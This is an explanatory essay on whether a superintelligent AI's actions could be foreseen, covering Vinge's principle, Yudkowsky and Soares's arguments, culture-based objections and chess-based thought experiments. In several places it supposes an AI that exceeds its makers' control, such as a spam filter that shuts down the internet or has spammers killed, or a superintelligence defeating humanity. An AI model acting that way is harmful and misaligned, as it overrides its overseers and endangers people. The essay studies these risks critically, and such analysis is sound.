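# Why intelligence differs from physical strength as a source of risk, and how far a superintelligent AI's capabilities can be predicted

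## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is a still hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that such a system could endanger the people who built it. Part of their case is that a more intelligent opponent poses a different kind of problem from a stronger one.

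Someone who has to wrestle a person twice as strong will probably lose, but can say in advance how, because the stronger wrestler uses familiar holds and throws with more force. Someone who faces a much better lawyer in court will probably lose too, but can't predict how, because the lawyer may find a precedent or a contract clause that the litigant never considered. A litigant who could list those moves beforehand would have much less to fear. Popular images of dangerous machines mostly emphasize physical strength. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* uses the example of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films, which has strength, armour and indestructibility but lacks extreme intelligence, the only feature worth worrying about according to the article.

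### Strength, intelligence and power

*Strength* here means the force and material resources that an agent can apply, including weapons and numbers. An agent is anything that acts to bring something about. *Intelligence* is the ability to find actions that achieve a goal, across many kinds of problem. *Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, from whatever source, so an army and a good negotiator both have it. *Capability* is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its goals. A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed towards. A chess engine has a goal in this sense because its moves are directed towards checkmate, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting.

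Strength and intelligence are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A rifle counts as strength during a fight, but inventing it took intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, mocks people who would bet on a gun against a clever mind, "as if guns had grown on trees", or on a fortune against one, "as if mice used money". How the two compare therefore depends on the time allowed, because the strength available is fixed over an afternoon but is largely a product of intelligence over a few centuries.

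"Intelligence" is a harder term, because people use it for at least three things. One is performance on tests. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate strongly with one another and with outcomes such as lifetime income, and psychologists call the common factor Spearman's *g*. Yudkowsky accepts these correlations but notes that their interpretation is controversial. He objects that *g* describes how humans differ from one another, not the gap between a human and a lizard. He likens the differences among humans to millimetre differences in height "among a species of giants".

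"Intelligence" can also mean book learning, as in the film character who is brilliant at chess and history but hopeless at parties. People who understand the word this way will reasonably object that politicians and pop stars do better in the world than nerds. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, respond in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree, but point out that charisma also comes from processes in the brain. They use "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice".

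In this argument, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for common features in dozens of definitions and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also express this mathematically as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, meaning every environment that could be written as a program, combined with every computable way of scoring the result. Nobody could run that test, but it makes the requirement of breadth explicit, since a program that plays superb chess and fails everywhere else would score next to nothing. What goes on inside the agent is irrelevant. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), even rejects as "either superfluous, or wrong" the limits on time or computing resources that some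 other researchers add to the definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides this into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to some outcome. Anyone can check predictions against what happens, so good predictors with the same information come to agree. Equally skilled steerers may still choose different actions because they want different outcomes, as two generals on opposite sides of a war do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that real systems do not have separate modules for the two, since predicting well also requires planning. For example, a physicist may have to design an experiment and find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

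A sceptic may still find the concept of intelligence too vague to support an argument. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. This is a fair reply to someone who concludes that there is no danger because the concept is vague. It is less useful for defending a claim such as "people cannot foresee what a far more intelligent agent will do", because that claim needs a definite meaning for "more".

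### Superhuman at one thing, or at nearly everything

Machines have outperformed the best humans in single fields for decades without anyone calling them superintelligent. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale that rates how well a system performs a task separately from how many tasks it can perform. For a given task, a system is competent if it outperforms more than half of people, expert above 90 per cent, virtuoso above 99 per cent, and superhuman if it beats everyone. On this scale AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, compares such systems to bees and beavers. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb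 structure.

Definitions of superintelligence require broad ability, but they differ in how much. In the best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). Arbital's version is stricter and requires better performance than any human on every cognitive problem. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares a system with the collective expertise of humanity. This standard is stricter still, because a machine could be better than any one person at almost everything and still do worse than all the world's specialists working together. The essay also describes superintelligence as "by definition unpredictable by us". An argument about danger should not start from that description, because making unpredictability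 part of the definition does not show that great intelligence leads to it.

As of December 2026, no AI system meets Bostrom's definition. But the strongest models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that develop them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at roughly the level of the median human. The paper concludes that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, so there may never be a period when machines are about as good as people at everything.

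### The five premises

The argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous partly because people could not foresee what it can do is a reconstruction from several writers. It runs:

1. Strength enlarges the effects of known actions, while intelligence finds new ones.
2. So people cannot foresee the actions of an agent far more intelligent than they are.
3. An advantage in strength does not reliably make up for this.
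4. High capability does not guarantee goals compatible with human survival.
5. Many possible goals would bring such an agent into conflict with people.

Therefore, building a superintelligence risks a catastrophe whose form nobody can specify beforehand.

The first three premises concern only what such an agent could do. Inferring from them what it would do is a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone reasons that bigger cheesecakes take more intelligence to make, that a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, and that the future will therefore be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason to think that the superintelligence would want to bake them. He finds the same gap in the reasoning of people who fear AI because it could wipe out humanity and of people who welcome it because it could save millions of lives.

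The premises about goals are meant to fill that gap. The claim that capability guarantees nothing about goals draws on the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. To illustrate the claim about conflict, The Conversation describes a spam filter that becomes intelligent and very powerful. It might reduce spam by shutting down the internet or having the spammers killed, and it would not need malice to do either. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of orangutans, whose forests people destroy without ill will because they have other uses for the land.

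Suppose the claims about goals are true but the claims about foresight are false. A powerful machine with bad goals would still be dangerous, but people could list its options and block them one at a time, much as a bank plans for robbery. They couldn't do this if the machine's actions were unforeseeable. Unforeseeable actions could also be beneficial, since an agent might find a cure by a route nobody had considered. Yudkowsky says he put "Positive and Negative" in the title of his paper for that reason.

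The conclusion is also modest. It is only that a risk exists, with no estimate of how probable it is or when anyone might build the machine.

### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012). He made this prediction before anyone had worked out the reasoning for it.

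The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) drew the contrast with strength in a *Science* paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He took up an old prediction by the novelist Samuel Butler that machines might come to rule mankind, which people had dismissed on the grounds that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. Wiener thought that the machines of Butler's day had indeed been less hazardous, since they "involved only power", but that those of 1960 had acquired a degree of thinking and communication. His evidence came from draughts programs that used the record of earlier games to adjust the weights in their own evaluation of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen", though they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game.

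Wiener, though, worried largely about speed. He allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but the understanding could come long after the machine had acted, too late for anyone to step in. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. His argument already contains an early form of the premise about capability and goals.

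The British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might become far more intelligent than humans. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He favored building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. He also acknowledged the danger, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

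Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, saw Good's proviso as the whole problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, and added that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He had noticed that science fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Beyond it, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Later writers gave the name "Vinge's principle" to the claim that one cannot predict exactly what an agent more intelligent than oneself will do.

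Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind that Wiener had not separated. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind running faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever add up to a human insight. Even if people can't predict what a merely faster mind will do, they can in principle work out afterwards what it did, as in the situation Wiener described. With a better kind of mind, they may not be able to work it out afterwards either.

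*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the history of the human species as an example. Humans had no great claws, teeth or armour, but they beat lions and wolves without matching them "claw for claw" because they created the terms of the contest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) builds on the same comparison: other animals have stronger muscles, humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The case is striking, but it is only one case, and Bostrom notes that the comparison breaks down in one respect: people get to make the first move because they will build the machine, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans.

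In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares present as nearly certain what earlier writers had called a risk. According to AI Frontiers' summary, they consider it an "easy call" that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but a "hard call" how it would do so. They also had evidence about goals that Good and Wiener lacked. Developers no longer assemble an AI from parts they understand, but use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Yudkowsky and Soares think the drives that emerge from this process are about as foreseeable as the peacock's tail was from the rules of natural selection.

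A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and names three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two questions correspond to premises in the argument above, but no premise covers the years before superintelligence. In the argument, a superintelligence faces people much as they are now, although by then they may have had years of practice with systems only somewhat weaker.

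## Why extra strength is easier to foresee than extra intelligence

A crane that can lift at most ten tonnes cannot lift fifteen, and if its arm reaches thirty metres, a car parked forty metres away is safe from it. Anyone can work this out without knowing what the operator intends. Force, energy and range limit every strong agent in this way. Extra strength raises these limits but doesn't add new kinds of action, so a crane twice as strong does the same job with loads of up to twenty tonnes.

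People have long built things that far exceed them physically. AISafety.info gives the examples of skyscrapers, bulldozers and aeroplanes. Bulldozers sometimes kill people, but in ways that a safety officer can list beforehand. If strength makes known actions more powerful while intelligence lets a machine find new ones, nobody could write such a list for a machine that exceeded people as far in intelligence.

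In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagines an onlooker who judges early humans by their physical abilities. Their fingers are too weak to break a tree and far too big to handle DNA, and their bodies can't excrete steel or get anywhere near hot enough to melt metal. These observations are correct, yet people went on to cut stone, forge iron and edit genes. They did so through long chains of intermediate steps, in which each tool made the next one possible. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as the power "to search paths through the great web of causality".

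Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster and deeper in metal vehicles they designed. The onlooker's limits applied only to the human body, not to the equipment that intelligence let humans build. To put a limit on an intelligent agent, an observer has to consider everything it could build or borrow, and everything it could persuade others to do. Physics still limits what the agent can do, but far less tightly than its body does.

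The savanna story benefits from hindsight, though. An onlooker who made the same forecast about crows, dolphins or chimpanzees would have been right.

### An illustration: the best of many options

A toy calculation illustrates what it means to treat intelligence as search, though no real agent has a list of options with known values. Suppose an agent examines a number of options, each with a value drawn at random, judges every value correctly, and picks the best. A more intelligent agent is then one that can examine more options.

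Suppose an observer has examined 1,000 options, and an agent has examined 1,000,000, including those 1,000, and chooses the best. Each of the million is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the observer has examined the agent's choice is one in a thousand, however the options' values are distributed. The observer will therefore almost certainly fail to foresee the choice.

How much better the agent does depends heavily on the distribution of the values. Suppose first that they follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected best of n draws, in standard deviations above the average: (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For 1,000 draws this comes to about 3.2, and for 1,000,000 to about 4.9. If the men in some country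 average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of a thousand will be about 198 centimetres and the tallest of a million about 209, so searching a thousand times as many men adds about 11 centimetres.

The result is quite different for a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth and city sizes, where most values are small but a few are enormous. With an exponent of 2 and a smallest possible value of 1, the chance that an option is worth more than x is 1/x². Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for any distribution, the chance that the next draw breaks the record after a large number K of draws is about 1/K, with some random variation. Setting 1/x² equal to 1/K gives a record of around √K. That is about 32 for a thousand draws and 1,000 for a million, so going from a thousand draws to a million makes the best option about 32 times as valuable.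 The exact averages are somewhat higher, but their ratio is the same.

| Distribution of values | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the average) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5-fold |
| Exponential (multiples of the average) | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9-fold |
| Pareto, exponent 2 (multiples of the smallest value) | 56 | 1,772 | 32-fold |

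In a domain of the first kind, extra intelligence acts much like extra strength. The agent picks an option nobody predicted, but the result is only moderately better than what the observer could have managed. In a domain of the last kind, the unforeseen option can be worth more than all the options on the observer's list combined.

Whether the payoffs from research follow a Pareto law is partly an open question. *Economic returns of research* argues that they do, so that a few rare discoveries dominate and the idea of a typical discovery may lose its meaning. Jones has evidence against this. If new ideas came from a Pareto distribution, a constant yearly flow of valuable ones could sustain steady economic growth, but the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially.

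Jones instead treats ideas as combinations of existing ingredients, like recipes. Ten ingredients, each either in or out, make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make more than a million. Going from ten ingredients to twenty therefore gives an agent the thousandfold increase in options from the example above. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the value of the best recipe does too, even when the values follow a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal. But most combinations may be bad (Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream"), and somebody has to find out which ones are good.

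A more intelligent agent might reject chicken ice cream without making it. In mathematics, it could go through many candidate proofs this way, because it can check a proof by thinking alone. Drugs would be harder, because the only way to learn whether a compound works may be to give it to patients and wait.

### Thresholds in strength

Increases in physical strength can also have surprising results. Two pieces of enriched uranium that are harmless apart can start a chain reaction when pushed together, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more than one further atom on average. Someone who had handled only small pieces and extrapolated from them would have expected the combined piece to behave like any larger lump of metal.

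Physicists can calculate where this threshold lies and how large the resulting explosion can be. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds roughly as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT, however it is arranged. But physicists can calculate these limits only because they understand fission. Before its discovery in 1938, an explosives expert who estimated the largest possible bomb from its weight would have been wrong by a factor of millions. Strength is easy to foresee when the observer already knows where it comes from, so the crane example makes strength look slightly more predictable than it is.

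The objection therefore narrows the contrast between strength and intelligence but doesn't remove it. People discovered nuclear energy by searching for explanations and testing them, not by throwing rocks harder. The atomic bomb is thus an example of people using intelligence to gain strength, and it was the kind of surprise that the premise attributes to intelligence.

Francois Chollet, a deep learning researcher, had argued that self-reinforcing processes are everywhere, from robots that help make better robots to investors who reinvest their profits, and that none of them explodes. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that a fission weapon is also a self-reinforcing process, and that it runs much faster than human neurons fire and is dangerous to stand near. This example refutes the claim that such processes never explode, but it gives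 no reason to think that AI development would resemble a bomb more than an investment portfolio.

### Chimpanzees, gorillas and culture

The best-known evidence that intelligence brings disproportionate power is the gap between humans and other apes. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls this the gorilla problem: gorillas and humans share almost 98 per cent of their genes but evolved along radically different paths. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* adds that human brains are only three times as large as those of chimpanzees. If such a small difference separates fishing for termites from landing on the moon, another might have results that are just as hard to imagine. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws the lesson that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, but warns that the comparison could mislead.

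*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, looks for similar cases among other species and finds little. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to suit themselves. Larger brains do seem to help some other animals. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a study which found that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, though that is far less than control over other species. The LessWrong post concludes that humans crossed some qualitative divide, and that nobody knows whether there is another above them.

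The timing of humanity's rise to power also fits poorly with the idea that intelligence alone produced it. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the discussion under that post, points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that significantly empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The great gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from smarter brains either. According to a summary of his chapter on the podcast Fluidity, superintelligence should scare people only insofar as it grants superpowers, and people should guard against specific, plausible ones. This is sensible advice for any power that somebody can name, but a list of such powers will be incomplete if intelligence finds actions that nobody anticipated.

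Chapman's dates are too late. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and no chimpanzee could have followed them. But the same researchers make the strongest case that culture, more than individual cleverness, explains how humans reached these places.

The main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the North West Passage with a select crew, an extensive library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone eventually died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins. The Netsilik people had lived there for almost a millennium. They knew how to sew parkas from autumn caribou skins, burn seal fat in stone lamps and spear seals at their breathing holes, and their name for the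 main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik, but only about two years to work out how to survive there. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, asked the Netsilik to teach him and returned home.

A whole people can also lose what it knows. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but could not work out how to make them, and went without for about forty years until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. A comparison with other apes also suggests that people rely on shared knowledge. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports that chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers on spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and quantity, and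 that humans stand out most in learning from others.

This evidence shows that a brain three times the size is not enough on its own to get a species to the Moon. It fits better with the idea of intelligence as search. A culture keeps the best options that earlier generations found, so each newborn does not have to start the search again. The Polar Inuit lost some of those options, and a few hundred clever people could not replace them in two generations.

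Culture and intelligence also overlap. Chimpanzees have some culture, but *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* notes that its high point is still fishing for termites with twigs, as it was ten thousand years ago. Boyd and his colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich says that cultural and genetic evolution have been entwined for more than a million years. He thinks natural selection produced the capacity for culture as a specialised ability, not as a by-product of intelligence. But that capacity is also a function of the brain, and a machine might have more of it.

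Comparing people with machines weakens the objection. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains cumulative culture as a way around the human brain's inability to copy information directly to another brain. Without teaching, each person's experience stays with that person. Software doesn't have this limitation, and AISafety.info notes that AI systems could copy themselves like files and share skills far more easily than people do. Language models also start with much of what humanity has written down, which people took much longer to acquire.

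Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a machine might not need the inheritance. Human knowledge of Go built up over generations of players and recorded games, and no individual could have reinvented it alone. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, surpassed all of it in three days. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same to the human grasp of scientific reasoning. The lack of an accurate simulator is a strong reason, at least in some subjects. The rules of Go are complete, so a program can play millions of games inside a computer and know for certain who won each one. Nobody can simulate seal hunting that accurately, let alone politics.

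### Clever people who do not run the world

Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that people with exceptional IQs do not achieve exceptional control over their surroundings, as they should if intelligence brought so much power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection by defining intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, which includes charisma and the ability that lets a soldier aim a rifle.

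In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky adds a biological argument. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and it could not have had complex mental machinery that theirs lacked. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination much. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal within a species, and people differ only in the details. Yudkowsky adds that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon.

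The point that people are much alike in intelligence is a good answer to anyone who treats the most brilliant human as the upper limit. But if people are too alike for their careers to show that intelligence brings little power, those careers can't show that it brings a lot either, so the case that it does has to rest on comparing species.

Another version of the objection is that determination or courage matters more than intelligence. AISafety.info replies that the processes that optimise the intelligence of future systems can also optimise those traits. One commenter on the article objected that more courage isn't always better, because it also leads people to charge into losses. "Intelligence" now includes charm, marksmanship and nerve, so it is hard to think of a success that would not count as evidence for it.

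### When the definition does the work

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, another LessWrong post, takes this to its end point by defining intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose what happens, even against active opposition. Under that definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means giving up control, and the post says there are "no extra argument steps necessary". This is true, but only because the definition already contains the conclusion. The definition also means that nobody can tell a machine is more intelligent until it has won. The dispute then becomes whether anyone can build such a machine, and a high test score would no longer count as evidence that they had.

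Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the same difficulty on their book's website, where they use the word "intelligence" for the capabilities themselves. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Chollet, saying that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this a gap in intelligence can "call it what you like". But to forecast a contest, people need something they can measure beforehand that affects the outcome.

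If intelligence is defined as the ability to find actions that achieve a goal, then it is a factual claim, not true by definition, that intelligence brings power. An agent could find the best action open to it and still lose because it lacks the means to win. The claim could also be false in a domain where the best of a million options is hardly better than the best of a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest measuring how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town, while Beth studies the map. Alice may get to the hardware store faster, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even lay out the streets of another town. They admit that there is no mature theory of this kind of generality.

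Klotz argues that the evidence from evolution is circular too. People measure a species' success by its technology and control over its environment, which intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Klotz proposes measuring how long a lineage lasts instead. Horseshoe crabs have been around for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions have not preferentially spared clever species. This is a real objection to calling intelligence the best adaptation. It has less bearing on danger, which depends on whether one species can decide the fate of another, and horseshoe crabs have never been able to do that. Klotz even thinks that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it.

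Among humans, different mental abilities correlate about as strongly as different measures of strength. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical test scores, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will probably continue to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make. The paper rejects the idea of a single line running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. If that is right, "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning for such a system, whereas "twice as strong" has a clear meaning for a crane.

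## Predicting a result without predicting the actions

People can often tell which of two agents is better at a particular task, even without a general scale of intelligence. In chess, for example, the better player is the one who wins more. This makes chess a good place to examine the premise that people cannot predict what a far more intelligent agent will do.

Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially boosted intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. An author has to think of everything a character does, so the character can't easily be cleverer than the author. The author can partly get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character makes in a second.

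Vinge's principle extends this difficulty to anyone who tries to predict a more intelligent agent exactly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. IBM's Deep Blue computer won a chess match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play equally well by making the same moves. So people who write a program that beats them at chess can't predict its moves exactly, at least "without machine aid".

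Deep Blue's programmers still had good reason to expect it to win. They had *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure of a more intelligent agent's actions but confident of their result. As a chess program improves, its programmers become less sure of its next move but more sure of how the game will end.

### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. At each junction, the visitor has no idea which way the friend will go, but is confident that they will reach the airport. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and made different turns.

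Most predictions, unlike the visitor's, cover the intermediate steps as well as the result. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by starting with where they are now and calculating forwards, step by step. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for minute 37. The visitor's reasoning gives only the destination, and it doesn't require knowing where the drive began.

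Yudkowsky uses a second example to ask what it means to believe that one player is better than another. Suppose a weak player tries to guess the moves in a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the best move they can find, so their guess in a given position is the same whichever player is about to move. Their belief that Kasparov is better changes only their prediction of who will win. It is still a real belief about the world, because a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against it.

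### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment shows why the odds of each move are not enough to predict the result. An observer who knows only the rules of chess watches Deep Blue play a club player and assigns a probability to each legal move before Deep Blue chooses one. If there are 20 legal moves, the observer might give each a 5 per cent chance. These odds are accurate in that exactly one of the 20 is played.

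Suppose Deep Blue were replaced with RandomBlue, a program that draws each move at random from the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. If the observer gives a move a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue plays it 5 per cent of the time. The observer gives each possible move the same probability for both machines, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. Twenty equally likely moves carry log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Over forty moves this comes to about 173 bits, with some 10⁵² possible sequences. If the observer is 99.9 per cent sure that Deep Blue will win, the uncertainty about whether it wins is

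−0.999 × log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits,

which is about 15,000 times smaller. A better-informed observer might narrow each move down to three equally likely candidates. That would still leave 63 bits of uncertainty about the moves, more than 5,000 times the uncertainty about the result.

RandomBlue's moves also carry 173 bits, and an observer who is 99.9 per cent sure that it will lose also has 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the result. Bits measure how sure the observer is, regardless of which result the observer expects.

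Suppose that in every position five of the twenty moves keep the game winnable and the other fifteen lose it, and that the observer can't tell which are which. RandomBlue plays a good move a quarter of the time, so its chance of playing forty in a row is (1/4)⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion trillion. Deep Blue plays one almost every time. The observer gives each move a 5 per cent chance with either player, but RandomBlue does pick its moves at random, whereas the observer's uncertainty about Deep Blue comes from not knowing which moves are good. The observer can still predict that Deep Blue will probably play one of the good moves.

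An observer with unlimited computing power could not hold both sets of beliefs. Such an observer could calculate the probability of every possible game and add up the probabilities of those that end in a win, so identical odds at every move would give identical odds of winning. But this observer would also see which moves were good, and would stop giving Deep Blue a 5 per cent chance of playing each bad one. A pinball machine has so few paths that an ordinary person who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. Chess has far too many possible games for this, so an observer with limited computing power has to base the forecast on how Deep Blue chooses its moves rather than on the moves themselves.

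Unpredictable moves are not by themselves a sign of intelligence. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the observer gave only a 1 per cent chance, the move is probably better than the observer realised, and the observer should become more confident that Deep Blue will win. If RandomBlue randomly picks the same move, the move is probably as bad as the observer thought.

### What the prediction of a result needs

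The visitor has to know the friend's goal to predict where the drive will end. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to stay another week, the friend's knowledge of the roads would make the visitor more likely to miss the flight. The friend also has to plan well enough and know the city well enough to achieve the goal. The visitor can be confident of the friend's ability without knowing any street names.

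The domain also has to reward ability. Intelligence doesn't improve anyone's chances at a fair roulette wheel. A good poker player will probably come out ahead over thousands of hands but often loses a single one. In tic-tac-toe, two competent players always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. Ability matters so much in chess that players use Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results, to predict the expected score between any two of them.

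An observer who is 99.9 per cent sure of a win needs a basis for that figure, and the best one is a long record. If a machine failed to win one game in a thousand, it would win 3,000 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Someone who has watched such a run can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and Soares's "easy call" that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is an example of Vingean uncertainty. But there is no record of any such conflict, so their confidence rests on comparisons with other contests, and people disagree about whether greater intelligence leads to success as reliably in the wider world as it does in chess. Someone watching a chess game can also list the legal moves, whereas people may not be able to list a superintelligence's options in the wider world, or even to recognise an effective one when they see it,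 a condition known as strong uncontainability.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof of something close to Vinge's principle. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

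1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The claim that anyone who can predict decisions can also make them doesn't account for time. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict its moves exactly. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculation, and nearly 70,000 years for a three-minute move. Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which has no time limit, this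 person would be as good at chess as Deep Blue. The reader is right, then, unless the principle includes a deadline. A prediction that comes after the move is no use to an opponent, which was Wiener's worry about speed.

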